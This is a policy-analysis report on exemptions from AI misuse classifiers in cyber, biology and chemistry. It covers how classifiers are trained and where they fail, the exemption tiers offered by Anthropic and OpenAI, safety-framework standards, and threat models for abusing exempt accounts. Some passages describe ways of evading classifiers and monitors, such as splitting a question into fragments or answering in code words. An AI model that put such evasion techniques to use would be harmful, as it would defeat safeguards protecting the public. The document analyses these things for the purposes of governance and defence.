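# Trusted access to frontier AI: exemptions from biological, chemical and cyber misuse safeguards

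## What misuse classifiers block and what an exemption changes

AI developers such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, run misuse classifiers on their most capable models. A misuse classifier is an AI system that reads a model's inputs and outputs and blocks those that could assist serious harm, chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons and with attacks on computer systems. The classifiers also block requests from virologists, vaccine developers and penetration testers (security professionals hired to test an organisation's systems by attacking them), who need much of the same knowledge. Developers therefore grant exemptions, which allow a named user or organisation to use a model with some misuse classifiers off or relaxed. A trusted-access program is a developer's standing procedure for granting exemptions to outside users after checking who they are.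 How much an exemption changes depends on what the classifier was blocking and on what else prevents the model from giving the user a harmful answer.

### Building a classifier

Anthropic's method starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of the content a classifier should block and the content it should allow (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). For chemical weapons, the blocked content includes acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals, while the allowed content includes high-school chemistry and common medications. Without the list of allowed content, the classifier refuses too much. When Anthropic first deployed such classifiers, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the constitution had three categories: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be permissible but are also relevant to the threat (Anthropic,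 *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Exemptions mostly concern the third category.

Sharma and colleagues then use the constitution to produce training examples. They prompt a helpful-only model, one that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, to write queries in every category and then both harmful and harmless answers to them. They translate and paraphrase these examples, wrap them in known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and have the helpful-only model write new attacks. They also add harmless material so that the classifier learns what ordinary requests look like.

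Two classifiers learn from this material. One examines the user's prompt. The other examines the answer while the model is still producing it, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Take an answer of T tokens with a label y, where y = 1 if the answer as a whole is harmful. After each prefix of T′ tokens, the output classifier estimates the probability p(y = 1 | t₁…t_T′) that the finished answer will be harmful. Training minimises

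L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁…t_T′)), summed over T′ = 1 to T.

The sum penalises a wrong estimate at every prefix, so the classifier learns to recognise harmful content early. The other term, with weight λ, is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which acts as a regulariser. In deployment, the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more harmful content but also more legitimate work.

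The classifiers mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get a model to answer most questions in a domain. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts against a prototype, invited testers found no jailbreak that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's across most of the test questions. The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions. A more practical version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not included in its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers, and it raised refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

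A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two ways around this design. An attacker could scatter fragments of a question through a long, innocent text, or have the model answer in code words that look harmless to a classifier that cannot see the prompt. The replacement system evaluates each answer together with its prompt. To save compute, a lightweight first check screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive second stage, and only the second stage can block. When run silently on live traffic, the finished system flagged about one exchange in 2,000 (0.05%).

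According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so a user can trigger one with text that somebody else wrote. The system passes many flagged cyber and biology requests to a less capable Claude model and tells the user it has done so, which lets the conversation continue.

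### Refusal training and offline monitoring

A misuse classifier is separate from the model it guards, so a developer can switch it off for one customer and leave it on for the rest. Refusal training changes the model itself, so the model tends to decline harmful requests wherever it is used. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes both safeguards. OpenAI trained its GPT‑5.3‑Codex model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and also runs classifier-based monitors. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) likewise describes real-time classifiers as an addition to training against harmful answers, which belongs to an older, lower level of protection.

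Offline monitoring is a third layer, which checks conversations after they have taken place. Because no user is waiting for an answer, it can use larger and slower classifiers, which Anthropic reports perform better than the real-time ones. These classifiers cannot stop an answer that has already been sent, but they can find jailbreaks that got through and count how often the real-time classifiers blocked something harmless. They also need stored conversations, so an exemption that relies on monitoring is hard to combine with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer does not store a customer's prompts and outputs.

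### How often legitimate work gets blocked

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran its classifiers on two public question sets. They blocked the prompt or the answer for 72.3% of the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test and 64.6% of those in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Anthropic reported these figures as coverage, meaning blocks it wanted, rather than as error rates. It did not expect to reach 100%, because both sets leave out the questions closest to its threat model. But a working virologist whose questions resemble those in the virology test will have most of them blocked, whether or not the developer considers the blocks mistakes.

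The same document reports that Anthropic retrained a classifier on machine-made variations of reported jailbreaks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the share of harmless questions it blocked (false positives) rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on GPQA-bio, a set of graduate-level biology questions. Anthropic thought that more training examples of harmless advanced biology could probably fix this. Still, blocking about one in five harmless graduate-level questions is a serious burden on anyone who works in the field, and the experiment shows that making a classifier more resistant to attacks can raise that share.

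These figures are from 2025, and newer ones measure different things. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately cautious safeguards that blocked almost all biology queries. Across all users, the safeguards fired in an average of under 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. In a self-published test from the same period, seconds0 gave the model 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam set, and the classifier blocked 43. It blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and 11 of 15 in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The test used only 15 questions per subject and nobody appears to have repeated it, but the pattern fits Anthropic's account of the launch.

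In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model in its tests. Much of the earlier blocking had come from what Anthropic calls a safety margin, very probably harmless requests that it blocks in case the classifier misjudges something close to the line. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026) reports a reduction of about 60%, but describes it once as fewer false positives and once as fewer interventions per session. The difference matters because Anthropic had at the same time decided to permit a kind of work that it used to block. Part of the reduction therefore reflects a change of policy, and an unknown part reflects a more accurate classifier.

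Neither percentage comes with a starting rate, so they don't show what share of harmless requests the classifiers still block. Anthropic's billing policy gives an indirect clue. The company charges customers for some requests that it refuses before any answer begins, but only in biology and two other categories, because its false-positive rates are lowest there. Cybersecurity is not one of the three, which suggests that its false-positive rate is higher.

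A classifier that flags one exchange in 2,000 across all traffic may still block a large share of pathogen researchers' work, because most conversations have nothing to do with pathogens. The overall rate therefore gives these specialists little idea of how often they will be blocked.

### Prohibited uses and dual-use requests

Many of these blocks are intentional, so better classifiers would not remove them all. A dual-use request is one whose answer serves both legitimate work and serious harm. Anthropic gives two examples from biology: live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Prohibited uses, by contrast, stay blocked for everyone, including exempt users.

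For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* classes ransomware development and mass data exfiltration (copying large amounts of data out of a victim's systems) as prohibited uses because they are "almost always used maliciously". Exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools count as high-risk dual use. The classifiers block both categories by default, and approved defenders can have only the dual-use block lifted. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained its classifiers to distinguish four categories, adding two milder ones. According to IT Brief, a technology news site, low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find, while benign use includes secure coding, patching and incident response. Anthropic acknowledged to its customers that many of the actions it blocks are part of routine professional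 security testing.

The words "almost always" show that even the prohibited class depends on a judgement of likelihood, and developers define that class differently. OpenAI bars its trusted users from creating malware. The current terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* allow approved red teams (groups that imitate attackers to test defences) to develop offensive tools and exploits. Those terms still prohibit denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage for everyone, along with any request that states a malicious purpose.

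OpenAI illustrates the difficulty with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". Suppose three people submit this request with the same file. One owns the product and wants to repair it. Another works for a testing firm hired by the owner and will send the owner the results. The third is an intruder who copied the file from the owner's server and wants to get back in. The classifier gives all three requests the same score because the text is identical, and the most useful answer to each is the same list of flaws. The three people differ in whether they own the code, whether they have the owner's permission to test it and what they will do with the list. The owner and the tester could state their authority in the prompt, but the intruder could make the same claim. A rule based only on the text must therefore allow all three requests or block all three. To distinguish between them, the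 developer needs information about the user from outside the prompt.

Developers can reduce the number of people who need such a check by narrowing what the classifiers block. Fable 5.1 now searches source code for vulnerabilities for any user, but it still passes requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and scanning compiled programs to a weaker model. Scanning compiled programs is probably restricted because owners usually have their source code, whereas outsiders often have only the finished program. Access to source code searches helps the owner in the example more than the hired tester, whose client may want a working exploit as proof that a flaw is real. The tester and the intruder would again be making the same request, so the developer can treat them differently only through an exemption.

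A block is therefore poor evidence of wrongdoing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* acknowledges that encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation. However, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton reproduces an error notice stating that his request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". Anthropic approved him for dual-use security work a few days after he applied.

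### Four ways to relax the safeguards

Phrases such as "reduced safeguards" and "permissive model" can refer to any of four technical arrangements, which leave different protections in place. Only the first two are exemptions in the strict sense, because they change the classifier, while the other two change the model.

In 2025, Anthropic switched classifiers off for the accounts of vetted customers. Its two reports from that May differ slightly in how they describe this. One refers to "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions", and the other mentions access to models whose output the real-time classifiers do not restrict. The difference matters because, with a classifier off altogether, nothing outside the model separates a dual-use request from a prohibited one when it is made, and only refusal training can stop the prohibited one. Offline monitoring continues, the usage policy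 still applies, and Anthropic keeps the right to turn the classifiers back on.

Such an account would be more useful to a would-be attacker than most jailbreaks, because an exempt user does not have to disguise questions and answers, and disguising them makes the model much less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreak techniques to Claude Opus 4, its score on a graduate-level science exam dropped from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

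**A classifier can be adjusted by tier.** It keeps running but has a shorter list of things to block. A tier is a level of access within a program, with its own criteria and permitted work. Anthropic's cyber program has had three tiers since October 2026. Prohibited uses stay blocked in every tier, as does hazardous biology, because approval for security work changes only the cyber safeguards. The model also keeps its refusal training, and Anthropic warns approved users that they may still encounter both model refusals and classifier blocks in work their tier allows. By default, program members must accept data retention, which keeps monitoring possible.

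Product names can hide this arrangement. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the successor to Mythos 5.1 is also available to customers through the verification programs.

**A separately trained permissive model.** The developer can instead train a version that refuses less within one field. In February 2026 OpenAI invited security teams to apply for "more cyber capable or permissive models", and GPT‑5.4‑Cyber is a later model of this type. Depending on the training, the model may still refuse requests outside the chosen field, and the developer can still run classifiers in front of it. OpenAI's usage policies continue to apply, including its ban on unauthorised testing. With a tier, the developer can tighten a classifier for one account, but a permissive model answers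 more freely for everyone who has access to it. Withdrawing that permission means withdrawing the model or putting a new filter in front of it.

**A helpful-only model.** This version has not been trained to refuse harmful requests in any field. Unless the developer adds classifiers, the only remaining protections are access controls and the logging and review of the model's use. Anthropic's cyber program does not offer customers such a model, but the company uses one internally as a baseline. In a public challenge on chemical-weapons questions, Anthropic compared answers from successful jailbreaks with those of a helpful-only model by counting the relevant details in each. The helpful-only model scored higher on seven of the eight questions, in one case by 9.6 points to 6.0. Sharma and colleagues also used a helpful-only model to write the harmful examples in their training data, so the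 people who build classifiers need access to one.

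## The standard that safety frameworks set for exemptions

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which protections it will apply to a model that has them. Misuse classifiers are one such protection, so a developer that exempts users from them needs a rule about what replaces them. The clearest published rule is the "trusted users" criterion in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It required Anthropic to establish when it may be appropriate to share a version of a model with reduced safeguards, and to demonstrate that "an alternative set of controls will provide equivalent levels of assurance". Anthropic named user vetting, secure access controls, monitoring, log retention and incident response as controls that might be enough in combination.

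The criterion was one of seven in Anthropic's ASL-3 Deployment Standard, part of a graded set of protections called AI Safety Levels. The standard applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had set no such threshold for cyberattacks, which it listed as a capability it was still studying and for which it would consider tiered access. So version 2.2 required Anthropic to show equivalence before lifting a biological safeguard for a vetted laboratory, but not before lifting a cyber safeguard for a vetted security firm.

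### What equivalence could mean

In safety engineering, assurance means justified confidence that a system is safe enough, so it depends on the evidence as well as the risk. Two equally safe arrangements may offer different assurance if thousands of hours of testing support one and only a written description supports the other. Anthropic didn't define the term in its policy or specify what the alternative controls had to be equivalent to.

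An exemption exists to let some dangerous requests through, so the criterion can't require that an exempt user's dangerous requests be as likely to fail as anyone else's. It could require that one exempt user pose no more risk than one ordinary user, which is a very demanding test. Suppose that 100 million people use the public product and that one of them each year gets serious help past the classifiers. An exempt user would then have to pose a yearly risk of no more than 1 in 100 million. Even if the approved scientist is entirely honest, a developer would struggle to show that the risk is that low, because a thief has reason to target the account.

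A more workable reading of equivalence is that an attacker should be no more likely to get dangerous help through the trusted-access program as a whole than by jailbreaking the public product, classifiers included. This reading fits the way Anthropic later argued its case. It also makes the program's size important, since every additional exempt account adds to the total risk.

### The criterion's history

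The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) already provided for exemptions through a clause on "tiered access", under which a select group of vetted users could receive a model with capabilities relevant to catastrophic harm. Their use had to be legitimate, beneficial and inseparable from the dangerous capability, and Anthropic had to be able to grant access "safely and with sufficient oversight". Its example was cancer research that draws on potentially harmful biology, done by a small group of researchers at organisations with strong and thoroughly vetted security. For the less capable models it was selling at the time, Anthropic would consider switching off its detection classifier only in a very few, extremely low-risk cases in which its own personnel took an active part.

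The 2023 clause limited exemptions by number and by need, but didn't specify how much protection "sufficient oversight" had to provide. Version 2.2 set a level of protection, but neither limited the number of trusted users nor required that their work be impossible without the dangerous capability. Anthropic could therefore expand a program to any size, provided that the alternative controls remained equivalent.

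Anthropic changed the rule in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The revision kept intensive red-teaming as a requirement for generally available systems. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic would instead require a combination of access controls and monitoring. The changelog entries for the next two versions list no further change to the rule, so the wording in version 2.2 probably dates from October 2024.

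On the same day, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for the new safeguards. Anthropic would vet potential partners for their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their use was, and this vetting would serve as a "compensating control" wherever a partner needed weaker safeguards. The term comes from security auditing, where it means a measure that replaces one an organisation can't apply. Auditors normally expect evidence that the replacement addresses the same risk as the original.

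### What the 2026 rewrite kept

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the earlier versions defined the protections needed at each capability level and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer has a section for the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which had contained the trusted-users criterion.

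Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, still provides for exemptions. For models that could help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" its existing ASL-3 protections, which include "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". Anthropic no longer requires a demonstration of equivalent assurance. It instead promises to maintain "equally or more robust measures over time", although specifics may change. Under the old requirement, the protections around exempt users were compared with the safeguard they were exempt from, whereas the new promise only compares Anthropic's later protections with its earlier ones. Anthropic could therefore keep the promise indefinitely while the safeguards against misuse by exempt users remained weaker than those for the public.

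It is also unclear how binding the promise is. It appears in a table with a column headed as the company's plan, but a footnote describes the same column as a summary of commitments made elsewhere. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the February version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The firmest relevant duty applies to protections that Anthropic describes in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic must either keep to those descriptions or track and report noteworthy changes. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Anthropic could therefore relax its vetting and disclose the change three months later.

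Part of the old test remains indirectly. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its products will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Exempt users also use those products, so a complete argument would have to cover them. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself but doesn't guarantee it, and the recommendation doesn't mention trusted users. Anthropic says it changed its approach because fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid, and it is better to focus on the argument a developer must make. That criticism of lists is fair, but it applies less well to the equivalence requirement, which left the choice of controls open and already asked for an argument.

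### How Anthropic argued that it met the standard

Anthropic has publicly argued its case under the old wording, in two reports that accompanied Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic said it would exempt entities that it already had a relationship with and that had gone through checks of their legitimacy, basic security measures and record of compliance with its usage policy. It concluded that this met the goal of "establishing criteria" for trusted users, but made no claim there about equivalence.

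The longer safeguards report quotes the whole criterion in an appendix, where Anthropic cites a two-sentence section on access controls as evidence for it. The main argument is in a list of seven ways an attacker might get sustained help with a weapon. Anthropic thought the most likely was a publicly known universal jailbreak. Threat variant 4 is the exploitation of a trusted user's exemption. The attacker either gains approval as a customer or exploits a customer who already has it, for example by stealing the customer's API key (the secret code that identifies the customer's software to the developer). Anthropic believed that its vetting process placed "significant obstacles" in the way. It counted continuing checks on trusted customers' usage, monitoring for leaked keys and security requirements for customers as part of that process. It judged the variant "overall unlikely".

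Whether this was enough depends on how strictly one reads the standard. Anthropic adopted what it called a largely qualitative interpretation, under which it had to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in front of them. It acknowledged that others might read the policy as covering every path, or as requiring perfect safeguards, and rejected both readings as disproportionate. It avoided numbers because, it said, nobody has solid real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons. But "significant obstacles" is an absolute test, and Anthropic never explicitly made the comparison that equivalence requires.

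The report contains some of the evidence needed to judge whether exemptions meet the criterion. Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to exist on no more than one day in every five to ten, and expected most such jailbreaks to make the model less capable. It considered attackers less likely to exploit an exemption than to use such a jailbreak. If that is right, the exemptions add less risk than the public product already carries, and they meet the criterion on the route-by-route reading. The argument is weaker on severity, because an exempt account is more useful to an attacker than most jailbreaks and may stay open for months, while a jailbreak may stop working within days. A less likely route can still carry as much risk if it gives attackers better help.

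### Which premises have evidence behind them

Anthropic presents its controls as a group, but they don't all work against the same attacker. A malicious applicant who wins approval gets his own valid key, so other customers' security doesn't hinder him. Someone who steals a laboratory's key bypasses the approval process.

| Control | Obstructs a malicious applicant | Obstructs a key thief | What Anthropic published in May 2025 |
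|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Yes | Only through its check of the customer's security | What it checks; no numbers of applications, refusals or mistakes |
| Monitoring of usage | Yes | Yes | That it takes place; no detection rate for exempt accounts |
| Surveillance for leaked keys | No | Yes | That outside firms do it; no count of leaks and no time to detection |
| Customer security requirements | No | Yes | That they exist; neither their full content nor any audit results |

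Only monitoring works fully against both attackers, and it is also what would prompt Anthropic to switch the classifiers back on, so the argument depends on it more than on anything else on the list. Anthropic planned to run its monitors on the accounts of bug bounty participants, whom it pays to find jailbreaks, to measure how well the monitors identify people who bypass the defences. This is a sensible test of whether monitoring catches jailbreaks, but it provides little evidence about exempt accounts, where an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak and dangerous-looking questions are normal. A vaccine developer who asks how to grow a pathogen should trigger a monitor many times a day, and reviewers must then decide which of those alarms indicates misuse.

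The whole analysis also depends on Anthropic's assumption that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers spread over weeks or months, which would give monitors time to notice him. Anthropic based this assumption on consultations with the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and experts at a workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It kept the detailed threat models secret, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. It also conceded that a person might obtain a useful plan quickly and then carry it out without the model, and that it had no confident view of how likely this was.

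The evidence for the classifiers is much stronger, and people who doubt them can examine it. In the public challenge on chemical-weapons questions, 339 people got past an earlier version on the first question, but only four of them got past it on all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and none needed less than 33. Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic tested the new classifiers on about 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, and they blocked 99.7% of them. One limit is that the classifiers tested in the public challenge were never deployed and were larger than the ones that were.

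Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of having an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of all its bounty participants. It compared an automated system with the bounties it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. The public reports of May 2025 describe no similar test of vetting, such as submitting false applications or misusing an exempt account to see how long detection takes. The published safeguards report is redacted, and the internal version may contain more. On the public evidence, though, Anthropic replaced a heavily tested safeguard with controls that it had only described, so if assurance depends on evidence, it did not show that the two were equivalent.

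Its judgement that the variant was unlikely could still be correct. The attacker in the 2025 threat model has roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of science. Such a person would find it hard to pass for an established research organisation with a clean record as an Anthropic customer, and anyone who could would probably have colleagues who already knew much of what could be learned from the model. This defence is good for small programs and amateur attackers, but it weakens as models improve. In version 3.4, Anthropic also plans for models that could help a well-resourced team design novel weapons, for example a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of leading universities. A team like that may own a real laboratory and have a plausible project, which is what vetting checks for.

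### Why assurance depends on the size of the program

Even if each exempt user is very unlikely to cause harm, a large enough program will produce cases. Let N be the number of exempt users, p the yearly chance that any one of them misuses the access or loses control of it, and d the share of cases that the developer catches in time. The expected number of uncaught cases in a year is

E = N × p × (1 − d).

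The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic, and nobody has published real values for p or d. They use a p of 1 in 10,000 and a developer that catches half of all cases in time. The last column gives the chance of at least one case, which is 1 − e^(−E) if cases occur independently.

| Exempt users (illustrative) | Cases a year | Uncaught cases a year | Chance of at least one uncaught case in a year |
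|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | about 39% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2.5 | about 92% |

The developer should expect one uncaught case every ten years with 2,000 users and 25 with 50,000, even if its vetting and monitoring remain equally good. To get back to one every ten years, the larger program would have to catch 98% of cases instead of half, or reduce the risk per user from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 250,000. Controls that gave equivalent assurance for the small program would have to become 25 times better to give it for the large one. Growth usually makes controls weaker, because a company that handles tens of thousands of applications can't examine each as closely as it examined the first few hundred.

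An uncaught case of misuse does not necessarily lead to catastrophe, because most people who misuse an exemption would presumably do something less serious than build a weapon, and most who tried to build one would fail for reasons unrelated to AI. How many uncaught cases a developer can tolerate depends on the subject. It might tolerate several a year in a program that lifts cyber safeguards, if each is an intrusion whose damage the victim can repair, but a single case could be too many in a program that lifts safeguards on dangerous pathogens.

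The share of cases caught in time also depends on how long an attacker needs. Suppose, again for illustration, that monitoring has a 10% chance of exposing a misused account in any given week. Over seven weeks, it would expose just over half of them, close to the figure used above. If attackers could get what they needed in one week, monitoring would expose only a tenth in time, and the program with 50,000 users would have 4.5 uncaught cases a year instead of 2.5. Anthropic's uncertainty about short interactions therefore directly affects exemptions.

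Real cases may also come in clusters. A single weakness in the vetting procedure can admit many bad applicants, and one compromised organisation can expose every employee who shares its access. Clustering doesn't change the average, but it produces years with few or no cases, when a program appears safer than it is. It also matters how users are counted, because in 2025 Anthropic exempted organisations, and an exemption for a company with 500 scientists is closer to 500 users than to one.

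Anthropic did not publish the number of exempt customers when it made its argument. The number was probably small, because Anthropic vetted customers manually and admitted only entities it already knew. Its safeguards report listed the changes that would make it re-examine its conclusions. For access controls, it planned to watch for reports of leaked credentials, especially from organisations with exemptions. It did not list growth in the number of exempt users, although on this arithmetic growth alone could overturn the conclusion that threat variant 4 is unlikely.

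### Trusted access in other frameworks

GovAI points out that frameworks like Anthropic's have influenced legislation, including the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York. The equivalence requirement did not spread in the same way. The 2025 versions of the three main comparable texts all mention some form of vetted access, but none sets an explicit equivalence test for it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind revise their frameworks regularly, so later wording may differ.

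OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) is the most open to exemptions. It treats trust-based access as one of several ways to protect against malicious users, alongside making the model hard to misuse and monitoring what people do with it. The test is whether the safeguards together sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, so OpenAI can count vetting as a safeguard without showing that it is as good as the classifier it replaces. This makes any single exemption easier to justify. However, the test covers total risk, so OpenAI would have to consider the size of a program to apply the test properly.

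The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists user verification as a possible safeguard. Its main requirement is a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable, which the company reviews before making the model generally available. The framework has no separate criterion for customers who receive a less restricted version of the model.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a mitigation. This example concerns a developer that restricts a new model to a few trusted customers before releasing it more widely. Vetting adds protection in that case, whereas in a trusted-access program it makes up for protection that the developer has removed.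 Signatories must keep a model's overall systemic risk acceptable, including the risk from exempt users, but the Code doesn't require them to compare the controls on those users with the safeguard they lifted.

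## Programs for cybersecurity work

OpenAI and Anthropic vet cybersecurity professionals to decide who can use publicly available models with relaxed safeguards and who can use certain restricted models. OpenAI began in February 2026 by relaxing safeguards for people who proved their identity. In April, Anthropic reserved its strongest model for a few dozen organisations. The two programs have since become more similar. Each now has a lower tier that ordinary security teams can join and stricter tiers for organisations whose testers attack systems with the owner's permission.

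### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI's program started as a pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, launched alongside GPT‑5.3‑Codex. It offered an automated identity check for individuals and a limited partnership for organisations that wanted more permissive models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The permissive models were available by invitation only. Members still couldn't use any model for data exfiltration, for creating or deploying malware, or for destructive or unauthorised testing. OpenAI moved quickly because it expected other developers to offer similar abilities soon, some in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It wanted defenders to have the tools first, and committed $10 million in usage credits for them.

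The April expansion was meant to reach thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI added tiers for members willing to prove more about themselves. The highest tier gave access to GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less security work and to reverse-engineer compiled programs, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers received the model first. OpenAI warned that these users might not be able to use it with zero data retention, especially through another company's platform, where OpenAI knows less about the user and the purpose.

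In May, OpenAI offered a preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes two sample requests that show how the access levels differ. The first was for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a published vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Standard GPT‑5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit, a vulnerable server to test it on and instructions. The second request was to run the exploit against a live internet address. GPT‑5.5 with trusted access declined, but GPT‑5.5‑Cyber built a tool to do it and tested the tool on a local server.

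Neither request includes a claim that the user has permission, so the answers differed only because of the access level. At the middle level, OpenAI continued to block credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on third parties' systems, and techniques for hiding in a system or keeping access to it. It described the preview model as more permissive than GPT‑5.5 but not significantly more capable. OpenAI released the full version in June (*Daybreak*, 2026).

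OpenAI reorganised the levels in August under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers that screen cyber requests to general-purpose models, while Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. The first of these was GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a version of the general-purpose GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows what Red adds by reporting how often each model answered a set of advanced requests, such as requests to bypass a login or chain several exploits.

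| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference to these requests, because GPT‑5.6 Sol's refusal training blocked nearly all of them anyway. For the most sensitive work, a tester therefore needs a different model, not just an exemption from the classifiers. The test provides little evidence of how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive work, since OpenAI chose advanced requests. It also measures willingness to answer rather than the quality of the answers. Only GPT‑5.6‑Cyber complied with one published example, which asks for a Mac program that gets around the system's password protection and decrypts the browser's cookies.

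### Daybreak's current levels and the exception for Astra

OpenAI now divides access as follows.

| Level | Intended work | Who can have it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Threat modelling, secure code review, patching | Any user | General-purpose models with normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Vulnerability triage, malware analysis, incident response, detection of attacks, checking that patches work | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on several general-purpose models, including GPT‑5.6 Sol and GPT‑6 Sol |
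| Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development, controlled vulnerability research | Approved organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Fewer refusals on more models, including GPT‑6 Astra; GPT‑5.6 Cyber; GPT‑6 Cyber after a separate approval |

Individuals applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey stored in software. These steps make an approved account harder to steal, but completing them doesn't guarantee approval. Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and planned work. After approval, the exemption stays off until an administrator enables it.

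OpenAI forbids members of every tier from compromising a system with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond the scope of their authorisation. It tells Red members that some safeguards may still block them, but does not say which.

GPT‑6 Astra complicated this arrangement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and the company had rated GPT‑5.6 Sol and GPT‑5.6‑Cyber as High. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed Astra in August after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. When OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies in the trusted-access program, but OpenAI declined to name its members.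 The company planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's calibration.

That extension has been partial. At first, only Red members had fewer refusals on Astra. Blue users can now have them too, but only inside an organisation that OpenAI has approved for Red. An independent researcher with Blue approval uses Astra with the same safeguards as the general public, but uses GPT‑6 Sol without the classifiers. For the newer GPT‑6.2 Astra, the exemption requires Red in all cases. In practice, the Critical rating raised the tier required for an exemption on the models that would be most useful to an attacker. The exemption for GPT‑6.2 Sol also requires Red.

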